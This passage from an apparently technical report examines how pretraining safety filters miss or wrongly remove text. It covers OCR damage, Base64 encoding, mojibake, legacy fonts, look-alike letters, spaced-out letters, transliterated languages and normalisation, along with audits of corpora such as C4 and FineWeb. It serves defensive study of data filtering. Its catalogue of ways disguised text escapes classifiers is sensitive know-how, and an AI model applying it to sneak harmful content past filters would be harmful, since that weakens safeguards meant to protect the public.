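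A filter that takes the higher of the two scores also produces the false alarms of both classifiers. Maini and colleagues rejected some models because of false alarms. One Llama model gave a score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. If OCR errors raise the scores of harmless text, as they may have done with the French bells, a combined filter will remove more of it.

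The test would also tend to miss garbled harmful pages, because GPT-4o-mini labelled the same extracted text that the classifiers received. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of models, reports a related problem in its own tests. One classifier selected both the training data and some of the test documents, so its blind spots may affect both.

### Thresholds and long documents

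Damage usually weakens the evidence in a text without removing all of it, so the threshold can decide whether a filter catches a damaged document. A simple classifier adds up its evidence as a number z and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z starts at −6 and rises by 1 for each of ten suspicious words in a document. With all ten intact, z is 4 and the score is 0.98. If damage hides two of them, the score is 0.88, and if it hides five, 0.27. The number of intact words needed for removal depends heavily on the threshold:

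| Threshold | Intact words needed |
|---|---|
| 0.939 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.0105 | 2 of 10 |

Anthropic chose the highest of these thresholds, and *Deep Ignorance* tested the other two. The table shows why a threshold that works well on clean text may be too high for damaged text. It doesn't rank the real filters, because their classifiers use different scales.

A lower threshold wrongly removes more documents, but Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the threshold is low enough and the language model is large enough to learn what it needs from the remaining text. The model still loses some useful ability. Using an OCR-error detector like the one in *Common Corpus* to lower the threshold only for documents that look damaged would reduce the wrongful removals.

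Classifiers can also miss dangerous content in long documents, because they can process only a limited number of tokens at once. The limit for gte-base is 512. If a pipeline truncates documents at that limit, the classifier misses anything dangerous after it, even in clean text. Damaged text can take more tokens per word, so less of it fits. At 1.3 tokens per word, a plausible figure for clean English, 512 tokens cover about 390 words. If each letter becomes its own token, they cover only about 100.

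Splitting a document into chunks avoids truncation. Maini and colleagues did this for their encoders and used the highest chunk score, much as *Deep Ignorance* did with its encoder. An average could hide an isolated dangerous passage, just as an average OCR confidence score can hide bad pages.

If a document is scored by its highest-scoring chunk, the classifier has several chances to catch a document with several dangerous chunks. Suppose damage has cut the chance of catching each one to 30 per cent. A document with one dangerous chunk then gets through 70 per cent of the time, and one with five gets through 17 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. A fault that affects every page, such as a bad character table, makes the classifier miss the chunks together. Splitting a document can also cut a dangerous passage in two and leave too little evidence in either chunk. Overlapping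 chunks would mostly prevent this.

Rathi and Radford's preferred method removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. In their tests on medical text, this preserved more useful knowledge than removing whole documents, for the same reduction in medical ability. It could work less well on partly garbled manuals. A document filter that flags one clean page can discard the whole manual, including the garbled pages, while a token filter would delete the clean passages it flags and leave the garbled ones in the training data.

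## Encoded, disguised and transliterated text

A harm classifier can often handle a few misspelt words because the words around them are intact. Encoding a text, decoding it with the wrong character table or writing it in another script changes nearly every word, which leaves little intact context. But someone who has the right decoder or font, or knows the language, can still read much of this text.

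### Base64 and other encodings

Base64 turns every three bytes of a file into four printable characters. Web pages use it to embed small images and fonts, and archived emails use it to store whole attachments. Most Base64 on the web probably holds images and other binary data, but some holds text.

Adding encoded words to a blocklist helps less than it might seem, because a word's encoding depends on how it lines up with the groups of three bytes:

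| Text | Base64 |
|---|---|
| poison | cG9pc29u |
| a poison | YSBwb2lzb24= |
| the poison | dGhlIHBvaXNvbg== |

A blocklist would need at least three encoded versions of "poison", and more for "Poison" and "POISON". A classifier trained on English would split any of these encoded strings into fragments unrelated to the word's meaning.

The language label for such a string can be close to arbitrary. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) explain why in *GlotCC*, using their own language identifier, GlotLID. GlotLID has the same design as fastText. It breaks text into runs of two to five characters and uses a formula to assign each run to one of a million entries in a table. The 26 Latin letters alone allow nearly 12 million five-letter runs, so many runs must share an entry. Even a run that never occurred in the training text is assigned an entry, and it counts as evidence for whichever language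 that entry is associated with.

*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, became a "trash bin" for computer code and badly decoded text in HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus. The team's earlier language identifier could only choose between about 200 languages, so it labelled such documents as one of them. This happened even though the pipeline dropped labels with a score below 0.5 and used rules to remove text that was not language.

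Quality rules treat each line of Base64 as one very long word, so an attachment can push a readable email over Gopher's limit on mean word length, as missing spaces can. Rules that require a minimum share of letters don't catch Base64, because 52 of the 64 characters in its alphabet are letters.

Developers who collect source code look for encoded data directly. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists patterns that match long runs of Base64, hexadecimal numbers and Unicode escapes, which write each character as its code number. These patterns are part of a set of filters for removing data files and other poor training material. *Common Corpus* reports using the same set on its code and also dropping SVG image files, which consist mostly of encoded shapes. The patterns detect encoded data without decoding it, so they can't distinguish an encoded icon from an encoded weapons manual.

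No developer appears to have described a pretraining filter that decodes encoded strings and checks the result for harm. Nobody seems to have published a count of these strings in an open corpus either. Developers may do both without reporting it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody does either.

### Wrong character tables and legacy fonts

A text file stores numbers, and software needs the right table to turn them into characters. Most web pages use the UTF-8 encoding. If a program reads UTF-8 text with an older Western European table, "café" becomes "cafÃ©", a kind of garbling that programmers call mojibake.

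Mojibake of this kind barely affects English, because both tables use the same numbers for unaccented Latin letters. An English blocklist still works, except for terms with Greek letters or other special characters. The entry "ifn-α/β" in the *Deep Ignorance* list, for example, would appear in a document as "ifn-Î±/Î²". In Russian, the same mistake changes every letter, so "да" ("yes") becomes "Ð´Ð°" and a Russian blocklist matches nothing.

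A program can often reverse the mistake exactly, because each wrong character still corresponds to one of the original numbers. It can't where the software has replaced unreadable characters with �, since that discards the numbers.

In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) ran a 224-language identifier over about 100 billion web documents and found a good deal of wrongly decoded text. They estimated that misrendered PDFs produced 90.8 per cent of the text labelled Varhadi, a language of central India, and 74.7 per cent of the text labelled Yucateco, a Mayan language. Text in old non-Unicode fonts made up most of what was labelled Aymara and Turkmen.

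To find the misrendered PDFs, they searched for letter pairs such as "íè" and "ñò", which appear when a program reads the common Russian pairs "ни" and "ст" in an old Cyrillic encoding as Western European text. Some of this supposed Varhadi was therefore probably Russian, or another language written in Cyrillic, with every letter consistently replaced.

Datasets for rare languages pick up this kind of text because other documents vastly outnumber those in the language. Safety filters tend to have low precision for the same reason, as harmful documents are also rare. In an example from Caswell and colleagues, 10,000 of 100 billion pages are in the rare language. If an identifier recognises 99 per cent of them and mislabels only 0.01 per cent of the rest, about 0.1 per cent of the pages it labels as that language are actually in it.

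A wrong language label matters for safety if the developer uses a separate blocklist for each language. A garbled Russian document labelled as Varhadi would be checked against the Varhadi list, if there is one. Even the Russian list would not match the garbled text unless a program repaired it first.

Kargaran and colleagues trained the language identifier GlotLID to label noise, using examples of mojibake, misrendered Arabic PDFs, binary files opened as text, spaced-out letters and repeated � symbols. Fedorova and colleagues used some of these examples to add a "not a language" label to their own identifier. Dropping every document with these labels would keep wrongly decoded harmful documents out of the training data, but would also lose harmless documents that a program could have repaired.

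Legacy fonts cause a similar problem in text that looks correct on the page. *Tamil Language Computing* (2024) describes how, before Unicode gave Tamil its own character codes in 1993, people typed it using fonts that drew Tamil shapes for the codes of Latin letters and punctuation. With the right font, the page shows Tamil, but a program that copies the text layer gets a jumble of Latin characters.

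These fonts stayed in use after the new standard was introduced. According to *Adapting the Tesseract Open-Source OCR Engine for Tamil and Sinhala Legacy Fonts* (2021), the Sri Lankan government's 2017 gazette used more than 20 Tamil and Sinhala legacy fonts. Each font can have its own table, so converting the text requires knowing which font the typist used. OCR avoids this problem because it identifies characters by their shapes on the page.

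*Agaram 2.5B* describes a 225-page textbook of spoken Tamil whose text layer yielded 320,902 characters, none of them in Tamil script. The Tamil was either in a legacy encoding or in Latin letters. A blocklist in Tamil script would have matched nothing in the book, and an English one could have matched only English passages or chance combinations of letters. A pipeline that measures the share of Tamil characters will normally discard such a book, so the more likely error is the loss of a useful document.

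Many Burmese websites use Zawgyi, an older encoding that assigns some of the codes in Unicode's Burmese range to different characters. A program that checks the script will still identify the text as Burmese, but the words may not match a blocklist written in standard Unicode. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) found that Zawgyi made up a large fraction of the web text in this script. Its pipeline ran a detector and converted documents to standard Unicode if they had more than a 50 per cent probability of being Zawgyi. This was done to improve data quality, not to help a safety filter.

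In 40 languages, they also removed stray spaces before the virama, a sign that many South and Southeast Asian scripts use to suppress a vowel or join consonants. A stray space inside a word affects a blocklist the same way in these scripts as in English.

### Look-alike letters, digits and inserted spaces

People trying to get past a moderator sometimes replace letters with digits or homoglyphs (characters that look alike), but people also produce similar text for innocent reasons. Chechen uses a letter, the palochka, that many keyboards lack, so people type the digit 1 instead. Some social media users decorate English with Cherokee letters that resemble Latin ones. Web designers insert soft hyphens, invisible characters that mark where a browser may break a word. Caswell and colleagues found German sentences containing soft hyphens in the collection for Zhuang, a language of southern China.

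People sometimes put spaces between letters for emphasis or in headings. Text spaced this way made up 72.1 per cent of the supposed Lambadi text and 58.2 per cent of the supposed Santali. Most of the supposed Chechen was Russian with spaces between the letters.

Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, measured the effect on four language identifiers. They altered sentences automatically, having checked that the identifiers scored almost perfectly on the originals:

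| Alteration | F1 after the alteration |
|---|---|
| Accents removed (Czech, Slovak, Vietnamese) | Above 0.80 for most identifiers |
| Look-alike letters (Czech, Slovak) | Above 0.90 for most identifiers |
| Look-alike letters (English) | Down to 0.54 for OpenLID |
| Digits in place of letters (English) | Above 0.70 for all four |
| Spaces between letters (English) | 0.12 for fastText, 0 for the others |

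Spacing is by far the most damaging because it breaks up every run of characters that the identifiers rely on. GlotLID may have scored zero partly because it correctly labelled the spaced-out text as noise. Version 3 has a label for such text, and if the researchers tested that version, choosing the label would have counted as a failure to recognise English.

Look-alike letters are probably a worse problem for a safety filter than spaced-out text. Spaced-out text usually fails the quality rules, but text with a few look-alike letters can pass them and still contain terms that a blocklist fails to match.

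In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) directly measured how altering text affects harm detection. They built a Polish safety classifier, also called Baszta, to screen text for chatbots, not pretraining data. It has 124 million parameters and labels text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested it on 520 harmful Polish prompts, altered in six ways, with and without a program that normalises the text first. The program replaces look-alike characters with the usual letters, closes up spaced-out words, shortens repeated characters and turns digits back into letters.

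The score is the average F1 across the five categories and was 0.496 on unaltered text. A prediction counts as changed when the classifier's yes-or-no label for a category differs from its label for the unaltered prompt.

| Alteration | Score | Predictions changed | Score with normalisation | Predictions changed with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 5.5% | 0.496 | 0% |
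| Digits in place of letters | 0.415 | 7.1% | 0.471 | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 10.0% | 0.485 | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.476 | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 2.6% | 0.486 | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 12.4% | 0.426 | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 8.7% | 0.473 | 3.0% |

With 520 prompts and five categories, there are 2,600 predictions for each alteration. Each alteration changed about 226 of them (8.7 per cent) on average, and normalisation cut this to about 78. The 8.7 per cent is not a miss rate, because some of the changes would have been new false alarms or corrected mistakes.

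Normalisation probably helps more here than it would on real web text. Górski and colleagues note that their program reverses alterations they made themselves, and that they also trained the classifier on three of the six (look-alikes, digits and missing accents). Those three lowered the score by about 0.04 on average, while inserted spaces and repeated characters, which the classifier was not trained on, lowered it by about 0.14. The smaller drop may mean that training on altered text makes a classifier more robust, but the alterations also differ in severity.

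The score is also unstable, because it weights every category equally and the benchmark has very few examples of some, such as vulgarity. Every prompt in the benchmark is harmful, so the test can't show whether normalisation makes the classifier flag harmless text more often.

### Languages written in another script

Many people type their language in Latin letters because it is quicker on their keyboard or phone. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) notes that this is common in text messages and social media posts, and that many of these languages have no standard Latin spelling. In the first two days after the developers of Agaram opened a chat model to the public, an AI annotator labelled 45 per cent of users' messages as "Tanglish" (Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English), while only 13 per cent were in Tamil script.

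Most of the language identifiers that Tichý and Libovický tested failed on transliterated text. FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID scored zero on every set of Cyrillic text converted to Latin letters. The fourth, Google's GCLD3, scored 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian with English-style spelling, but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. All four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script.

The available labels explain much of the zero score. GlotLID's labels combine a language with a script, such as "Russian in Cyrillic". An identifier with no label for Russian in Latin letters can't give the right answer, however familiar the words are. Google's identifier has separate labels for a few romanised languages, including Russian and Bulgarian, which probably explains its better scores.

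*Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (2023) found that none of the existing language identifiers it reviewed supported romanised text in Indian languages, except Google's CLD3, which recognised romanised Hindi. Romanised Hindi and Urdu are especially hard to tell apart because they share most of their everyday vocabulary and no longer differ in script.

Adding a label helps but doesn't solve the problem. Serbian is a useful case because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin script, so researchers don't need to convert the text artificially. OpenLID-v2 recognised only the Cyrillic form, and people who inspected the Bosnian part of HPLT 3.0 found that half of it was Serbian in Latin letters. Fedorova and colleagues then trained version 3 on both forms. It recognised the language of 31 per cent of 94 Serbian Twitter users and 54 per cent of 1,060 passages from parliamentary debates, compared with none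 before. Many of the remaining errors occur because Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian are closely related, so results might be better for other languages.

An English-only pipeline would probably drop a Hindi manual in Latin letters because of its low English score. Gopher's stop-word rule might not remove it, because the rule requires only two English stop words, and "the" and "to" are also common Latin spellings of the Hindi words for "were" and "then".

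A multilingual pipeline is more likely to keep the manual but mislabel it. Most of the text that Caswell and colleagues collected as Uyghur was actually Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Some pipelines also check the script. GlotCC attaches a warning to a document if at least 10 per cent of its characters don't match the script of its label, and Kudugunta and colleagues removed sentences from their translation data if less than half of the text was in the expected script. Such checks remove transliterated text whether or not it is harmful.

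If the manual does reach the safety filter, a blocklist in the native script can't match it. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes a pipeline for 22 Indian languages whose toxicity lists were compiled with human help, and any such list would need the Latin spellings as well. Repeated words help the filter less than they do with random OCR errors, because someone who writes "zeher" for "poison" will often use that spelling throughout. Technical terms may be easier to catch, because people who mix languages often keep the English name of a chemical or a piece of equipment, which an English blocklist would match.

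Extra spellings also cause false matches. The Hindi words for "lentils" (दाल) and "branch" (डाल) start with different letters in Devanagari, but people write both as "dal" or "daal" in Latin letters.

An English-trained classifier would recognise mainly the English words in the manual. The identification scores don't show how much harmful text it would miss, because they measure only how well the language is labelled. A fair test would give a classifier the same harmful and harmless sentences in both scripts. The tests of Anthropic's weapons filter don't show this either, because they use questions from WMDP and MMLU, which are in English.

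Human-written examples for training a better classifier are scarce. *Agaram 2.5B* was trained on about 1.35 billion tokens of romanised Tamil, but people wrote only about 0.02 billion of them. The rest came from machine translation and other models. A classifier trained on such a mix might learn the regular spellings that software produces and still perform poorly on the ones people use.

### What normalisation can damage

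Unicode's NFC, the mildest standard form of normalisation, merges different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" stored as a single code or as "e" plus an accent. It rarely does harm. Stronger forms catch more disguised text but also erase differences that matter.

Computer code depends on spaces and line breaks. The tokeniser for the first Agaram model collapsed every run of spaces and line breaks into one space, so the model never saw a line break in training. The developers later tested that tokeniser on 320 multi-line samples of code and 204 of verse, and it reproduced none of them exactly. Turning digits back into letters can also damage code, for instance by changing the variable "x1" to "xl".

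Formulas lose meaning in a similar way. NFKC, a common and stronger form of normalisation, turns superscripts into ordinary characters, so "10⁻³" (a thousandth) becomes "10−3", which looks like a subtraction. If a program also replaces the Greek letter ρ with the similar-looking Latin p, the gas equation p = ρRT becomes p = pRT. Closing up spaced-out letters would turn the list of variables "x y z" into the single word "xyz".

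In multilingual text, characters that seem to disguise a word may be its correct spelling. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") is made up of letters that all have Latin look-alikes, and a program that replaces them produces the English word "cop". A developer can avoid most such errors by replacing look-alikes only inside words that mix two scripts, although this would miss a disguised word made entirely of look-alikes. Similarly, a zero-width space inside an English word is usually an error, but Persian spelling uses an invisible zero-width character to separate parts of a word.

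Some changes to a text, such as removing accents, cannot be undone with certainty. In Polish, "sąd" means "court" and "sad" means "orchard", so without accents a program can only guess from the context which word the writer meant. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore accents for this reason, and because their classifier already performed well without them. They also excluded web addresses, email addresses and numbers from normalisation.

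Automatic repair can also damage text that was never broken. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the Burmese pipeline will sometimes convert, and so scramble, a document that was already in standard Unicode. A higher threshold would avoid some of these errors but leave more Zawgyi unrepaired.

Developers can avoid most of this damage by normalising a temporary copy for the safety filter and training the model on the original. The filter can also check both versions to catch terms that normalisation has altered. This approach requires extra computation and, like looser keyword matching, causes more harmless words to match a listed term.

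Such false matches are common even without normalisation. Kudugunta and colleagues tried toxicity word lists on translated sentence pairs, looking for a toxic word in one language with no counterpart in the other. In 40 languages, the lists flagged more than 3 per cent of the documents. Much of the flagged text in Chinese and Korean was pornographic, but in most of the other languages the flagged words were harmless and were only spelled the same as a toxic word. The lists for several languages included words such as "mercy" and "purity", so they also flagged text from the Qur'an. The researchers concluded that the filter was unusable for most of their data.

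## What audits of large training corpora have found

Researchers audit finished corpora to find out what filters actually removed or kept, since tests with altered text show only how a filter could fail. Most audits cover open corpora such as C4 and FineWeb because outsiders can download them.

### What C4's word list removed

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of English web pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its safety filter dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and sexual words, such as "sex". The list was originally compiled to keep these words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

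*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the word list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6 per cent, but removed 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A rule that acts on a single match tends to remove long documents, because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

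Much of the removed text was not pornographic. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to trigger removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removals in this small sample were correct, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

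The researchers also used a statistical model to label each document with its most likely variety of English:

| Most likely variety | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The model learned these varieties from tweets and US census data, so its labels for web pages are rough. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the removed documents were offensive. But a sevenfold difference is hard to explain by labelling errors alone. After filtering, African American English was the most likely variety for only 0.07 per cent of C4's documents.

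C4 also contains OCR text from scanned patents on Google Patents, the corpus's largest single source. Some of the older foreign patents went through OCR and then machine translation into English. Dodge and colleagues note that OCR misspells some words and drops others, but they don't report how much harmful text the list missed in these patents.

### Whose text other filters remove

Other filters, like C4's word list, affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters and found that C4's list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. A fastText classifier removed 0.9 and 0.3 per cent respectively. The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

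Part of the gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed, though it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. A developer may want to remove those mentions, but doing so still changes how often women appear in the corpus and in what roles.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on the same sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. Guardrails are models built to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

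Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people, 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 99.3 per cent of those that mentioned Central Americans, the audit's most extreme result. These rates are so high because the comparison excluded sentences that no filter had flagged. They show which filter was responsible for a removal, not how often filters remove such sentences from the web as a whole.

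Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the ones a filter had flagged. One of these came from a review that praised a film's drag queen as a stand-in for a late activist. The researchers had picked many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so filters could be wrongly removing a smaller share of ordinary flagged text. The students agreed with each other on only 85 per cent of their judgements.

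Filters that don't use a document's text also make wrongful removals. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) describes version 22.01 of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus that labels a document "adult" if its web address is on a blocklist of about 3.7 million entries. The label applied to 32,870 of 52 million French documents. The team read the first 100 labelled documents and found 77 correct labels and 23 wrong ones. Two of the 23 mislabelled documents were from LGBTQI+ websites, and most of the others came from sites that didn't belong on the list, perhaps because the addresses had changed hands. Some of the explicit documents were educational.

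Like the sample of removed documents in *Deep Ignorance*, these checks reveal wrongful removals but not misses.

### How much harmful text remains

The early audits of remaining text looked mostly for hate speech and pornography. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took 1 per cent of the files in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2020, which gave them 5,835,339 pages after language filtering. They looked for hate speech in three ways:

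- DELIMIT, an encoder trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24 per cent of pages.
- HateSonar, a simpler classifier trained on tweets and web forums, flagged 4.02 per cent.
- A list of hateful terms flagged 6.38 per cent, counting only pages with at least three matches.

The three methods produced similar totals but often flagged different pages. The list picked up racial slurs, for instance, while HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy. The list's result also depended heavily on the cut-off. Requiring only one match per page would have raised it to 17.78 per cent, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16 per cent.

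*What's In My Big Data?* has the clearest example of an audit result that depends on the detector. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora with a word list and with a classifier trained on Wikipedia and Twitter text. They counted a document as toxic if it contained a listed term, or if the classifier flagged any of its sentences:

| Corpus | Toxic by word list | Toxic by classifier |
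|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.01% | 5.75% |
| mC4-en (English part of a multilingual C4) | 0.15% | 6.09% |
| RedPajama | 7.88% | 10.3% |
| OpenWebText | 13.8% | 16.47% |
| S2ORC (academic papers) | 16.55% | 10.52% |
| peS2o (a cleaned version of S2ORC) | 17.0% | 9.56% |

For C4, the two results correspond to about 36,000 and 21 million documents. C4's builders had already used a similar word list to remove pages, so a second list was bound to find little. The 0.01 per cent figure shows that the first filter worked as designed, but it is almost no help in estimating how much toxic text is left.

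The classifier's figure of 5.75 per cent may be too high. Elazar and colleagues don't report its precision on these corpora, and counting a document as toxic because of one sentence inflates the rate for long documents, just as removing a document for one flagged chunk inflates their removal rate. This length effect may partly explain why academic papers look more toxic than most of the web corpora.

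The same researchers read 100 matches for each kind of personal data, where they could find that many, to estimate how often a pattern's matches were real. They wrote that recall was hard to estimate. Measuring it requires knowing what personal data a pattern missed, and auditors have no list of those cases.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger detector, GPT-4 Omni with detailed rules, to label 3 million English web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The rules separate "toxic" pages, which promote or enable harm, from "topical" ones, such as news reports and medical advice on the same subjects.

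| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4 has far less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl but almost as much content about illegal activities. That fits a filter based on sexual vocabulary, although the pages may come from different crawls. Hacking and smuggling made up most of the illegal category, and weapons knowledge had no category of its own.

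The topical pages are the ones a crude filter is most likely to remove wrongly. C4 had about three of them for every toxic page. They may also partly explain the earlier figure of 5.75 per cent for C4, if the older classifier flagged some discussions of hatred or violence as well as text that was itself hateful or violent.

Mendu and colleagues tested their detector on 491 pages that two specialists had labelled. Its recall for toxic pages was 0.79 and its precision was 0.87. Recall fell to 0.55 when the same rules were given to Gemini 2 Flash, and to 0.03 with a version of DeepSeek's R1, because the researchers had tuned the wording for GPT-4 Omni. An auditor using Gemini or R1 would probably have reported much less toxic text in the same corpora.

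HarmFormer is a small model trained to reproduce GPT-4 Omni's labels with little enough computation to be used for filtering. It found 81 per cent of the pages that GPT-4 Omni had labelled toxic. If GPT-4 Omni finds 79 per cent of all toxic pages, HarmFormer should find about 64 per cent (0.81 × 0.79), plus any that GPT-4 Omni missed but HarmFormer happens to catch.

Stranisci and colleagues came closest to counting what a set of filters had missed. They ran the three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences (1.5 to 4.2 per cent) as unsafe.

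The filters were not designed to catch many of these sentences. Meta's Llama-Guard mostly flagged sentences for privacy and intellectual property. Another 6.7 per cent of its flags, or between 260 and 720 sentences, were for "indiscriminate weapons", and none of the four filters screens for weapons content.

But a guardrail called MD-Judge also flagged 2,948 sentences under representation and toxicity, which three of the filters target. If MD-Judge is right, the filters missed them. It may often be wrong, because the two students would have kept 91.3 per cent of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read. At that rate, a person would remove only about 260 of the 2,948.

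### What people found when they read the text

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) is the largest manual audit. 51 volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five multilingual datasets. They labeled each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all, and marked offensive or pornographic lines. In 15 of the 205 collections, none of the sampled lines were correct.

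Three of the datasets came directly from Common Crawl. The figures here give every language equal weight:

| Dataset | Wrong language | Not language | Pornographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translated pairs) | 9.44% | 31.42% | 5.30% |
| OSCAR | 6.26% | 6.54% | 0.48% |
| mC4 | 15.98% | 11.40% | 0.36% |

These problems are mostly in small languages. When the researchers weighted each language by its size, the share of mC4 in the wrong language fell to 2.33 per cent and the non-language share fell to 5.01 per cent. The volunteers mainly checked the smallest collections and languages they could read, so neither set of figures describes a whole dataset exactly.

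mC4's builders also removed pages with a word list, which mislabelled pages can escape. The volunteers marked few mC4 lines as pornographic, but they could mark only what they could read. A line consisting of "������", one of the audit's examples of non-language, could once have been anything.

This audit also exposed the weakness of address lists. The volunteers had marked 0.48 per cent of lines in an earlier version of OSCAR as pornographic, or 1.63 per cent when weighted by language size. OSCAR 22.01's blocklist labelled only 0.06 per cent of French documents as adult. The versions and units differ, but Abadji and colleagues took the gap as a sign that their list was missing a lot of adult content.

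### Why audits miss damaged text too

All the detectors in these audits except the OSCAR address list run on the extracted text, as the filters do. If extraction has turned "firefly" into "re y", an auditor's word list will miss the term, just as the developer's did.

In the earlier example, the filter missed 69 of 1,000 harmful documents: 19 clean ones and all 50 that extraction had ruined. Suppose an auditor checks the remaining corpus with a different detector that performs equally well on clean documents and also misses every ruined one. The auditor finds about 19 misses and concludes that the filter's recall is 98 per cent, when it is actually 93.1 per cent.

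The detectors also behave alike in ways unrelated to extraction. Stranisci and colleagues measured how far each guardrail agreed with each filter using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. C4's word list scored about 0.5 with two of the guardrails, higher than any other filter. One explanation is that the guardrails, like the word list, respond strongly to sexual vocabulary. If so, text in which that vocabulary is missing or misspelt could get past both.

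Test sets can have the same problem. To build their 491-page test set, Mendu and colleagues first ran a broader prompt over a million web pages and kept about 50,000 candidates. The prompt had missed none of the around 200 harmful pages they checked it on, but those pages came from search engines, which usually return readable text. A garbled harmful page that the prompt missed had little chance of entering the test set, so it couldn't lower the measured recall.

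None of these audits reports misses separately for badly extracted text, PDFs or different scripts. A few contain figures that come near it.

Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups by perplexity under a language model trained on high-quality text. The high-perplexity group should contain most of the garbled pages, along with slang, product listings and many other kinds of text.

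| Detector | All pages | Lowest-perplexity third | Highest-perplexity third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual terms, three or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| Hateful terms, three or more | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

DELIMIT flagged almost the same share of pages in both outer groups. The flag rate alone doesn't show whether hate speech is equally common in both, or is more common in the high-perplexity group but missed more often there. Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similarly weak link between quality and harm. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all mentions but more than 90 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

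The closest evidence on documents that began as PDFs comes from the two academic corpora, because software extracted S2ORC's text from PDFs and LaTeX source files. But papers also differ from web pages in length and subject, so their higher rate of word-list matches can't be attributed to extraction.

OSCAR 22.01 could support a better comparison. It labels documents as adult based on their web address, not their text, and as "noisy" if they contain too few letters. Researchers could take the documents from pornographic addresses and check whether a text classifier catches a smaller share of the noisy ones. Abadji and colleagues counted the documents with each label but not those with both. The noisy label would also miss most kinds of damage that leave letters in place, such as merged columns.

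### Sampling the text that a filter kept

The most direct way to measure misses is to have people read a random sample of what the filter kept. Suppose they read 3,000 documents and find no harmful ones. If a share p of the kept documents is harmful, the chance of drawing none is:

(1 − p)^3,000

This equals 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. If more than one document in 1,000 were harmful, a clean sample would be unlikely, so 0.1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. For a clean sample of n documents, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n. In a corpus of 410 million documents, it still leaves room for a lot of harmful text:

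| Documents read, none harmful | Upper bound on harmful share | Harmful documents there could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4.1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 410,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 41,000 |

Finding three harmful documents in a sample of 3,000 would put their share of the corpus between about 0.02 and 0.29 per cent, or 85,000 to 1.2 million documents.

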